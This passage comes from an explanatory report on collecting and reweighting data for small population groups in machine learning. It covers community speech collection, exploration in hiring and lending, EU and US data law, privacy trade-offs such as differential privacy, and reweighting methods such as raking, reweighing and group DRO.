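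Volunteer contributions still have to be screened, and the project needed about 18 clicks for each usable one. Reaching 1,000 people with the three darkest skin tones this way would take at least 67,000 contributions and 1.2 million clicks. For this reason, Ward and colleagues suggest targeted outreach or more global data collection.

The labels are also limited because dermatologists had only the photographs and whatever the contributors chose to report. When three dermatologists reviewed a case and the contributor had answered ten questions, they could suggest a diagnosis 93% of the time, compared with 59% when there was one dermatologist and no answers. Asking more questions could therefore recover some missing labels without recruiting anyone else.

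### Speech collected by the speakers' own communities

Many languages have almost nothing online to scrape. Kenya has more than 60 languages, and over 50 of them have no public digital resources. Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026), in *AfriVoices-KE*, recorded about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,777 native speakers of Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. In a quarter of the recordings, people read sentences aloud. In the rest, they answer a question or describe a picture in their own words, which captures dialects and switching between languages.

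The team, mostly from Kenyan universities, recruited participants through local mobilisers, often respected figures who knew the community. The team set quotas of 50% for each sex and at least 15% for each of five age brackets. Participants recorded themselves on their phones with an app built for the project, and reviewers checked the recordings.

Local recruiters helped overcome distrust, but there were still too few participants over 50 and, in some areas, too few women. Many participants didn't want to give their identity number or phone number, and some expected cash as soon as they finished. The recording app did not work reliably on older, cheaper phones, and poor connections made uploading difficult in rural areas. Since older and poorer speakers probably use such phones more often, the app may have undone some of what the quotas were meant to achieve.

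Other projects give communities more control or look for even rarer speakers. For *WAXAL* (2026), a speech collection covering several African countries, local universities and organisations led the recording and kept full ownership of the data. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a pilot in Ghana with Akan speakers who have cerebral palsy, a cleft palate or a stammer. Its organisers worked with speech therapists and community groups, who already know many of these people, so they did not have to screen the general population to find them. African Next Voices, a consortium supported by the Gates Foundation, aims to record tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 languages, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025).

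### Learning by accepting uncertain applicants

Outreach cannot reveal whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan or done well in a job. To fix this problem, known as selective labels, an institution has to accept some people it would normally turn down. Computer scientists call this *exploration*, as opposed to *exploitation*, which means choosing whoever looks best on current evidence.

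Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied the idea to choosing which job applicants to interview. Their algorithm works in a loop:

1. Train a model on past interviews to predict an applicant's chance of being hired.
2. Score each new applicant $x$ as $\hat{p}(x) + \alpha B(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the predicted chance and $B(x)$ is a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger the less $x$ resembles people whose outcomes the model has seen, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts.
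3. Interview the applicants with the highest scores.
4. Add their outcomes to the data and repeat.

Suppose a company has interviewed 400 people with a common background and hired 80 of them, or 20%. It has also interviewed 16 people with a rare background and hired two, or 12.5%. The standard errors are about 2 and 8 percentage points. A model that only exploits will always choose the common background, so the company will never learn whether the 12.5% was due to chance. Adding a bonus of two standard errors to each rate gives scores of 24% and 29%, so the company interviews more people with the rare background. If their rate is still 12.5% after 80 interviews, their score falls to about 20% and the company stops, but if the rate turns out to be 25%, it continues.

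Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on almost 89,000 past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. Compared with the company's recruiters, it selected people who were more likely to be hired, and it more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, from about 10%. An ordinary model without the bonus also improved the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. In simulations where a group's quality changed over time, the exploring algorithm detected the change sooner.

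However, the algorithm never chose real interviewees. Most applicants had never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated how they would have done, partly by comparing strict and lenient recruiters. They also measured success by whether the company hired someone, not by how well that person did the job. If interviewers are biased against a group, exploration will estimate a biased outcome more precisely.

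A more serious objection is that the people accepted bear part of the risk. A failed loan can harm a borrower much more than a failed interview, which takes up a few hours of an applicant's time. Suppose a bank lends $5,000 each to 200 randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, and 50 of them default. The bank can then estimate the default rate for such applicants at 25%, give or take 6 points. If it loses $3,000 on each default, that estimate costs $150,000, not counting interest earned on the other loans. The 50 borrowers are left with debts and damaged credit records. And because the bonus is largest for unfamiliar applicants, most of the experiments would involve people from groups that are scarce in the data.

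Refusing to explore also harms the 150 people who would have repaid a loan but don't get one. But that doesn't entitle a bank to experiment freely on the other 50. It can limit the harm by starting with smaller loans, accepting only applicants just below its usual cutoff, and absorbing the losses without reporting defaults to credit bureaus. In bail decisions, some of the risk falls on possible victims of crime, who have no say in the experiment, so exploration is much harder to defend.

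### Choosing a method

| Method | Whom it reaches | Main cost | What the data can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling with screening | Anyone in the frame who responds | About 100 contacts per member of a 1% group if everyone answers, fewer if the group is concentrated in known districts | Estimates for the group and the population, with margins of error |
| Time-and-place sampling | Visitors to listed venues | Mapping and staffing the venues | Estimates for people who go there |
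| Adaptive cluster sampling | Groups that live close together | Fieldwork of unpredictable length | Estimates that are right on average but unstable |
| Respondent-driven sampling | People with contacts in the group | Payments for taking part and recruiting | Rough estimates, if the assumptions hold |
| Paid crowdsourcing (FHIBE) | Online workers who read English | About $383 a person, without salaries | Tests of models, but not how common a trait is |
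| Health volunteers (All of Us) | Patients at partner sites and online volunteers | More than $500 million in 2023 | Links between traits; population rates only after correction |
| Search advertisements (SCIN) | People who look up symptoms on a phone | About 18 clicks per contribution | Training and testing on common, recent conditions |
| Community-led recording (AfriVoices-KE) | Speakers whom local mobilisers can reach | Local staff, payments, an app and reviewers | Training and testing of speech models |
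| Exploration | Applicants whom an institution would normally reject | Failed loans or interviews, partly at applicants' expense | Outcomes for the kinds of people accepted |

Developers can combine these methods by using volunteers for training and a random sample for testing. A model can learn from volunteers as long as they have the same outcomes as other people with the same recorded features. The test set must also represent the whole group, because the average error measured on it depends on who is included. For the city's 1% group, developers could collect most of the training records through clinics and community organisations, and spend the screening budget on a random sample of a few hundred members for testing.

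## What do consent, privacy and the law allow collectors to do?

To test a model on a random sample of the city's 1% group, developers have to know who belongs to it. They then hold a list of names, addresses and diagnoses that a thief, an employer or a hostile government could use against the people on it. Undocumented migrants, for example, often avoid official records because they fear such a list.

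Developers who don't record group membership avoid the risk of keeping a list of a group's members, but they can't tell whether their model fails that group. Privacy law has mostly treated the list as the greater danger. In 2026 the European Union made it easier to use group membership data to check for bias, while the United States removed one of lenders' legal reasons to check.

### Articles 10 and 4a of the EU's AI Act

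The AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring, lending, education and medicine as high-risk, and Article 10 sets the rules for their data. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training and testing datasets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Developers must look for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and act on what they find. They also have to identify gaps in the data and state what they assume the data measure. Stating these assumptions should expose proxies, such as health spending used in place of illness.

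The article sets no minimum number of records and doesn't define "sufficiently". It allows developers to combine several datasets to meet the standard, so they could add a separate collection of records from a small group.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally prohibits the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health, genetic data and sexual orientation. A developer therefore needs an exception to check for bias by ethnicity or disability. Age and sex are not on the list, so developers can compare men with women fairly freely.

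The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, widened one such exception and moved it to a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the developer applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including *pseudonymisation*, which replaces names with codes.
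- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

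Organisations that use high-risk systems can rely on the same exception, as can developers and users of all other AI systems and models. They can use it only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The exception allows them to test for bias but does not require it.

Two of the conditions can make it harder to gather enough data on small groups. The ban on access by other parties appears to stop two hospitals with 30 such patients each from pooling their data under this exception. Because the data must be deleted, a developer who updates the model a year later may have to collect them again.

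Only developers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias, and that duty hasn't started. The Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a type of system lawfully on the market by the relevant date doesn't have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. A company could launch a diagnostic model in July 2028 with hardly any records from a small group and keep selling it unchanged.

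### Objections to Article 4a

The legislators justify the wider exception by arguing that bias can also come from the organisations using a system, or from systems outside the high-risk list. They give the example of software that scores applications for public permits.

There is a statistical case too. Developers could already use sensitive data with people's explicit consent, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose a model is wrong about 300 of a group's 1,000 members, and that these 300 trust its owner less. If 20% of them and 50% of the others agree to an audit, the auditors will see 60 errors among 410 people, a rate of 15% when the truth is 30%. A hospital that already records ethnicity can now include everyone. (The exception is less useful where no record of the group exists, because people can still decline to say.)

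The EU's data-protection authorities supported the change in principle. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the processing itself does. But the European Commission's draft required the data only to be "necessary", and they wanted to restore "strictly necessary". They also wanted to limit the exception for other systems to cases where the possible harm was serious enough. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Parliament and the Council both restored "strictly necessary". The final text lists kinds of harm but doesn't set a threshold for how serious the harm must be.

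Europe's networks of equality bodies and human-rights institutions also broadly endorsed the extension. In a joint statement attached to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), they distinguish between collecting sensitive data to audit a finished system and collecting them while developing one. They say both can be legitimate, but each needs its own justification, or collecting such data will become routine.

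Campaigners were more hostile. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other groups, argues that pseudonymisation protects detailed records poorly because AI tools can often work out who the people are. It also objects that oversight is lacking for systems outside the high-risk category, which escape most of the Act's requirements. The second objection is hard to answer, because developers decide for themselves whether the data are strictly necessary, and data-protection authorities can investigate only if they find out about the processing.

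The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* warns of "turning inclusion into extraction", with companies using videos of signing or recordings of atypical speech without the person's consent and without paying them. The fear is reasonable, since correcting a bias can mean retraining the model on such recordings. The strict necessity requirement should at least rule out such use where a company could have asked for consent and paid.

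### American law on faces, loans and trials

American rules vary by state and by industry. The strictest well-known law on face data is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face or hand geometry. Before a private organisation obtains any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for their actual losses if those are higher.

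The Illinois Supreme Court used to count every scan as a separate violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). In 2024, the state limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. Canter (2026) reports in *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* that a federal appeals court has now applied this change to older pending cases. Under the old rule, a company that scanned six photographs of each of 10,000 Illinois residents without permission could have faced claims of $60 million to $300 million. It would now face claims of $10 million to $50 million, which is still enough to make a cautious collector leave Illinois out.

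The act has wide exceptions. It doesn't cover photographs themselves, although courts have allowed claims over face scans taken from them. It also exempts medical images, information captured from patients in health care, and government agencies, so it restrains a company building a face dataset much more than a hospital or a police force.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. Home loans are the main exception, because the government requires lenders to ask about race, ethnicity and sex to monitor discrimination. Lenders may also ask as part of a formal test of their own compliance. Otherwise, auditors of car loans or credit cards usually have to guess applicants' race from surnames and addresses.

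The reason to audit has also weakened. *Disparate impact* occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others, as when a credit score rejects more good borrowers in one group. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

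Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015. For other credit, the rule reduces both the legal risk of measuring gaps between groups and lenders' incentive to measure or close them.

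The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that for-profit lenders can no longer run them in practice. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes the change more narrowly, as limits on targeting customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. Either way, lenders lose a source of data, because these programmes let them lend to people their usual criteria would reject and see who repays.

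A 1993 law requires clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and minorities. In December 2022 Congress told companies to give the FDA enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity for most late-stage drug trials and many device studies. This duty applies only to trials that start enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. The agency issued a draft in June 2024, took it offline in January 2025 after Trump's orders against diversity programmes, and restored it the following month under a court order. Because only final guidance starts the 180 days, the FDA can delay the requirement by not finishing it.

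### Collecting faces in the name of fairness

In 2019 Google wanted its new phone to recognise darker-skinned faces reliably. That October, the New York *Daily News* reported that contractors had offered people $5 gift cards for face scans, and that in Atlanta they had sought out homeless Black people. Some workers said their managers had told them to call the scanning a "selfie game" and to hide that the phone was recording. Google suspended the work.

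Earlier that year, IBM had released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs with measurements of each face, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the photographers had licensed them for re-use, but IBM had not asked the people in them for permission. Illinois residents sued IBM and companies that had obtained the collection. Microsoft won its case in 2022 because too little of its conduct had taken place in Illinois.

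Both projects were trying to close a real gap, like the one Buolamwini and Gebru had just measured. Neither needed deception or secrecy to do it. FHIBE shows that collecting data without them is feasible, since its participants gave written consent and could withdraw.

Withdrawing data only works while the collector controls the copies. In 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about 10 million web photographs of nearly 100,000 people. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan later found that researchers had kept using it and datasets derived from it in hundreds of papers.

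### When a group would rather be absent

Informed consent from every participant may not be enough, because data about some members of a group reveal things about the rest. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe living in the Grand Canyon, for research on diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration from Asia, which contradicts the tribe's own account of its origins. The published results would have affected even members who had given no blood. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining blood.

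*Indigenous data sovereignty* is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection and use of data about them, as nations and not only as individuals. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance sums up its demands as CARE: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. This can mean that a tribal council approves each study, or that data stay on the community's own servers. A community can also refuse research, as the Navajo Nation has done through a moratorium on genetic research in place since 2002.

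A community can collect a large amount of data and keep control of it. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media asked the public to record phrases in te reo Māori, and about 2,500 people supplied some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku built its own speech recognition from the recordings and still controls who may use them.

Others argue that some groups are better off missing from the data. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein objected to making the technology work better on Black people when the police would use it against them. In an extreme case from China, a test of face-recognition software included a "Uyghur alarm", according to an internal Huawei report that the research firm IPVM published in 2020. Better accuracy would make such a system more harmful to Uyghurs.

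The main reply to Hassein's argument is that a system can still be used on people who are missing from its training data. British police used their face-recognition program on Black people even though, at some settings, it was far more likely to produce a false match for them than for White people. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a program wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Hassein's argument is therefore strongest as a case against using the technology. If the technology is used anyway, a group left out of the training data is still surveilled and also faces more errors.

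A group may also have nobody who can refuse on its behalf. The Navajo Nation has an elected government, but people with dark skin or a rare disease don't. Someone could reasonably give a skin image to a cancer detector and refuse a photograph to the police, which is possible only if the collector can enforce limits on re-use. If a group does refuse, developers shouldn't assume that good results elsewhere carry over to its members. They should state that nobody has tested the model on the group, and a hospital should hesitate to use it on those patients.

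### Why privacy costs small groups more

Even a collector with good intentions and full consent has to keep the data from exposing people, which is harder for a small group. Suppose the city publishes medical records without names but with each person's district, year of birth and sex. With 100 districts, 80 birth years and two sexes, there are 16,000 combinations, and about 62 residents outside the 1% group share each one. If the records also show who belongs to the group, about 54% of its 10,000 members are the only member with their combination. A neighbour who knows those four facts about one of these people can look up their diagnosis.

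Real records usually contain more than four facts. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

One common defence, *k-anonymity*, is to publish a record only if at least $k$ people share its combination of attributes. With $k$ set to five, the city could publish nearly all of the majority's records but would have to withhold 99.6% of the group's. It could instead merge the districts into ten and the birth years into decades. That would put about 62 members of the group in each combination but remove detail a model might need.

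*Differential privacy* offers a more formal guarantee. It adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about whether any particular person was in the data. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ by one person, a randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it when, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by at most about 11%. The $\varepsilon$ values of all questions about the same people add up, so a total budget of 1 split evenly across ten questions allows 0.1 for each.

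The standard method for publishing the number of ill people in a group adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ people, or about 14 people when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The noise is the same size for every group, so it matters far more in a small group. In this table, 5% of the group is ill, the group's size is public, and the errors are standard errors in percentage points.

| People sampled from the group | Sampling error | Error from privacy noise | Combined error |
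|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

For 100 people the published rate is useless, while for 100,000 the privacy is practically free.

Training a model this way has a similar effect. At each step, the usual method calculates how much each person's record would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, adds the changes together and then adds noise. The records that would change the model most are often those it predicts worst, which tend to come from rare groups. With a limit of 1, a typical record with a change of 0.5 keeps its full influence, but an unusual one with a change of 5 loses 80%. The noise then obscures the combined influence of ten people more easily than that of a thousand. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan,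 Poursaeed and Shmatikov found this pattern in a model that predicted people's sex from photographs. The model was already less accurate on darker-skinned faces, and private training widened the gap.

Newer results are better, at least for large datasets. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays, and at an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.9 the average AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Private training mostly didn't worsen disparities by age or sex, though there were signs that performance fell more for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups. Berrada and colleagues (2023) started from models pretrained on public images, and their private medical classifiers showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones did.

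These formal guarantees are weak, however. An $\varepsilon$ of 7.9 allows one person's presence in the data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 2,700, although real attacks usually achieve far less than this worst case. Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of privacy-preserving medical models and found that strict privacy often severely reduced accuracy, that the losses fell unevenly on demographic groups, and that most studies hadn't checked for this unevenness.

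Developers with a few hundred people from a tail population can't assume that results from 193,311 X-rays will apply to their data. They can still limit the error that privacy protection adds by keeping the records on a secure server and publishing very few figures. If they use a total privacy budget of 1 on a single question instead of ten, this error falls from 14.1 points to 1.4 for a sample of 100, which is less than the sampling error.

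## What can reweighting do when no new data can be collected?

Sometimes developers can't get more records from a small group, because its members refuse, the law forbids it or the money has run out. They can still change how much each existing record counts. Survey statisticians have corrected lopsided samples this way for decades. Reweighting works less reliably in machine learning, partly because a large neural network can fit its training data so closely that the record weights stop mattering.

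### Deriving the weight

An *importance weight* is a group's target share divided by its share of the data. If $t_g$ is the share that group $g$ should have and $\alpha_g$ is the share it does have, the weight is

$$w_g = \frac{t_g}{\alpha_g}$$

Suppose testers multiply a model's error on each record by the weight of that record's group, then take the average. A share $\alpha_g$ of the records comes from group $g$, and the expected error on them is the group risk $R_g$. The expected value of the weighted average is therefore

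$$\sum_g \alpha_g \times \frac{t_g}{\alpha_g} \times R_g = \sum_g t_g R_g$$

The data's shares cancel, leaving the error the model would have in a population with the target shares. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many samples. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the same proof in a more general form, where the weight is a record's probability in the target population divided by its probability in the data.

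If the target is the city's population and the data already match its makeup, every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect. To help a small group, developers have to choose a target that gives it more than its population share, such as equal shares for both groups. In the city's training set of 9,900 majority records and 100 from the 1% group, equal shares require weights of about 0.505 and 50. If the error rate is 5% for the majority and 30% for the small group, these weights raise the average error from 5.25% to 17.5%. Halving the small group's error would then lower the average by 7.5 percentage points, while eliminating every error on the majority would lower it by 2.5.

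### The price in precision

Half of that weighted average now rests on 100 people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the effective sample size that such weights leave:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The weights in the example add up to 10,000. Their squares add up to about 2,525 for the majority and 250,000 for the small group. Dividing 10,000² by 252,525 gives 396, so the 10,000 records are about as informative as 396 equally weighted ones. This calculation assumes that the averaged quantity has the same variance in both groups. For the error rates above, the standard error rises from 0.2 points without weights to 2.3 points with them.

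Adding more majority records would hardly help. Even with a million of them, the effective sample size would stay just under 400, because the small group would still have only 100 people.

Rolf and colleagues prove that weights are usually a second-best solution, because for almost any combination of weights and sample allocation, another combination has the same expected result and a lower variance. In the combination with the lowest variance, each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the model's errors on that group. If those standard deviations are equal, the best weights are equal too, and only the allocation determines how much each group influences training.

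### Post-stratification and raking

Survey statisticians usually weight on several attributes at once. In *post-stratification*, they divide the sample into cells, such as combinations of age and language, and weight each cell by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. This requires knowing the population share of every cell. If they know only the totals for each attribute, they can use *raking*. They scale the weights so that the language totals match the population, then scale them again so that the age totals match. The second step slightly disturbs the language totals, so they repeat both steps until both sets of totals match.

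The 1,000 patient records from the earlier coverage audit show the difference.

| Cell | Records | Share of residents | Post-stratification weight | Raking weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main language, under 70 | 750 | 71% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Main language, 70 or over | 170 | 17% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Other language, under 70 | 70 | 9% | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| Other language, 70 or over | 10 | 3% | 3.00 | 1.70 |

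Raking matches the totals for language and for age exactly, but the ten older people who speak another language are weighted to represent 1.7% of the city instead of 3%. This happens because raking keeps the sample's relationship between age and language, which here differs from the city's. An intersectional group can therefore remain underweighted in data that look balanced on each attribute separately.

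Neither method can help a cell with no records, since its weight would be its population share divided by zero. Statisticians merge an empty cell with a neighbouring one, assuming that the missing people resemble the people in that cell. They also often cap very large weights, accepting some bias for a steadier estimate.

Even in cells with plenty of records, weighting assumes that the people sampled resemble the people missed. Suppose half of the city's older speakers of other languages have been to hospital. Of those, 30% have the disease, compared with 10% of the other half. The true rate for the whole group is 20%, but the hospital's records will give about 30% whatever weight its patients from this group receive. Weighting by education and race did not solve this kind of problem in the Household Pulse survey.

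### Reweighing groups and outcomes together

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a method, usually called *reweighing*, that changes how outcomes are distributed within groups instead of how large the groups are. Each combination of group $s$ and outcome $c$ gets the weight

$$w_{s,c} = \frac{P(s) \times P(c)}{P(s, c)}$$

Reweighting gives each combination of group and outcome a weight equal to the share of records it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. Suppose a company hired 40 of 200 applicants from group A and 400 of 800 from group B.

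| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 40 | 8.8% | 4% | 2.20 | 88 |
| A, rejected | 160 | 11.2% | 16% | 0.70 | 112 |
| B, hired | 400 | 35.2% | 40% | 0.88 | 352 |
| B, rejected | 400 | 44.8% | 40% | 1.12 | 448 |

Group A still makes up a fifth of the weighted data, but both groups now have a hiring rate of 44%. Equalizing the rates can be reasonable if past hiring was unfair, but not in medicine if one group really is ill more often.

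In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested reweighing on simulated datasets of 10,000 people whose recorded outcomes were all correct. The event to be predicted occurred in 10% of group B and in about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, which made up either a fifth or half of the data. They trained six kinds of model with and without reweighing, tested them on held-out people, and repeated the simulation 3,000 times.

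Reweighing narrowed the gap in missed cases whenever the groups' case rates differed, at least with logistic regression, the main model tested. When group A was a minority with the higher case rate, the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. But about three quarters of that improvement came from missing more cases in group A, where the share of missed cases rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. When the higher-rate group was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2 points, while the lower-rate minority's share fell by 11.2 points.

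Reweighing pulls each group's predicted risks towards the overall rate. Since the larger group mostly determines that rate, the smaller group's predictions move further. For the minority with the higher rate, the shift was −0.26 in log-odds. A patient in that group whose true risk is 50% then gets a prediction of about 44%, and everyone in the group with a true risk between 50% and 56% drops below the model's 50% threshold.

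All six kinds of model missed more cases in this minority, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree had almost no gap to begin with, and reweighing created one of 4.3 points in the other direction. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would usually have seen an improvement with no apparent downside.

Ionescu and colleagues point out that reweighing may help if a group's rate looks low only because doctors miss its cases. Even then, the correction can be partly wrong. In the earlier example of two equally ill groups with recorded rates of 18% and 12%, reweighing would bring both to 15% if the groups were the same size. Their true rate is 20%, so the 12% group's rate would become more accurate and the 18% group's less accurate. An audit of missed diagnoses would be a better basis for correcting either rate.

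### Copying records and throwing them away

Developers can also balance the data by *resampling*. *Oversampling* here means drawing a small group's existing records repeatedly, not recruiting more of its members as in a survey. On average, this has the same effect on training as weighting them. In the city, each record from the small group would appear 99 times as often as each majority record, which makes it easy for a flexible model to memorise those 100 people. (Generating new artificial members instead of copying real ones raises other problems.)

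*Undersampling* discards majority records until the groups are equal, leaving 100 of each. By Kish's formula, this cuts the effective sample size from 396 to 200, yet it often works well with neural networks. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows why in an artificial example. The data had a misleading feature that predicted the label for most records, a reliable feature that was harder to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. With ordinary training, the model relied on the misleading feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. After undersampling, the misleading feature no longer predicted the label, so the model used the reliable one instead. Weighting also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

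Discarding data also has theoretical support. *Support vector machines*, a type of classifier, place the boundary between two classes according to the records closest to it, and a larger group tends to produce more extreme records. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that when extreme values are common, cutting every group to the same size can lower the error on the worst-served group.

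### Why large networks can cancel the weights

A simple model cannot fit every training record, and the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. A large network can often fit every record almost perfectly, including the 100 from the small group. Its training error is then close to zero for every group, and multiplying the small group's error by 50 leaves it close to zero. The network may still do badly on new members of that group, but the weighted training error does not reflect this.

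For simple networks, mathematicians have shown that long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The location of this boundary depends on the positions of the records, not their weights. Byrd and Lipton tested whether something similar happens in realistic networks by training them to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a theory of this fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

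*Regularisation*, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, can restore some of the weights' influence. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters (an *L2 penalty*) did so, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With an L2 penalty, the influence of a given weight, such as 50, depends on the strength of the penalty.

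Stopping training early also preserves the effect of reweighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network distinguished the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so a digit ten times rarer takes about three times as long. Weighting removes that delay, but both versions reach the same result if training continues.

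### Group DRO

Fixed weights also have to be chosen in advance, and a group's size is only a rough guide to how much help it needs. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or *group DRO*, adjusts the weights during training to minimise the error of the worst-served group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\hat{R}_g$ for its average training error on group $g$. In the version by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats these steps:

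1. Draw an example $(x, y)$ from one of the groups and calculate the model's error $\ell$ on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the error, with the size of the adjustment multiplied by the group's new weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x, y))$$

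where $\eta_\theta$ is the model's step size and $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest. With two groups at 0.5 each and $\eta_q$ at 0.1, an error of 1.0 raises a group's weight to 0.525, while an error of 0.2 raises it only to 0.505. Over many steps, the weight accumulates on whichever group has the larger errors. This resembles the adaptive sampling that Abernethy and colleagues proposed for data collection, but it reuses existing records.

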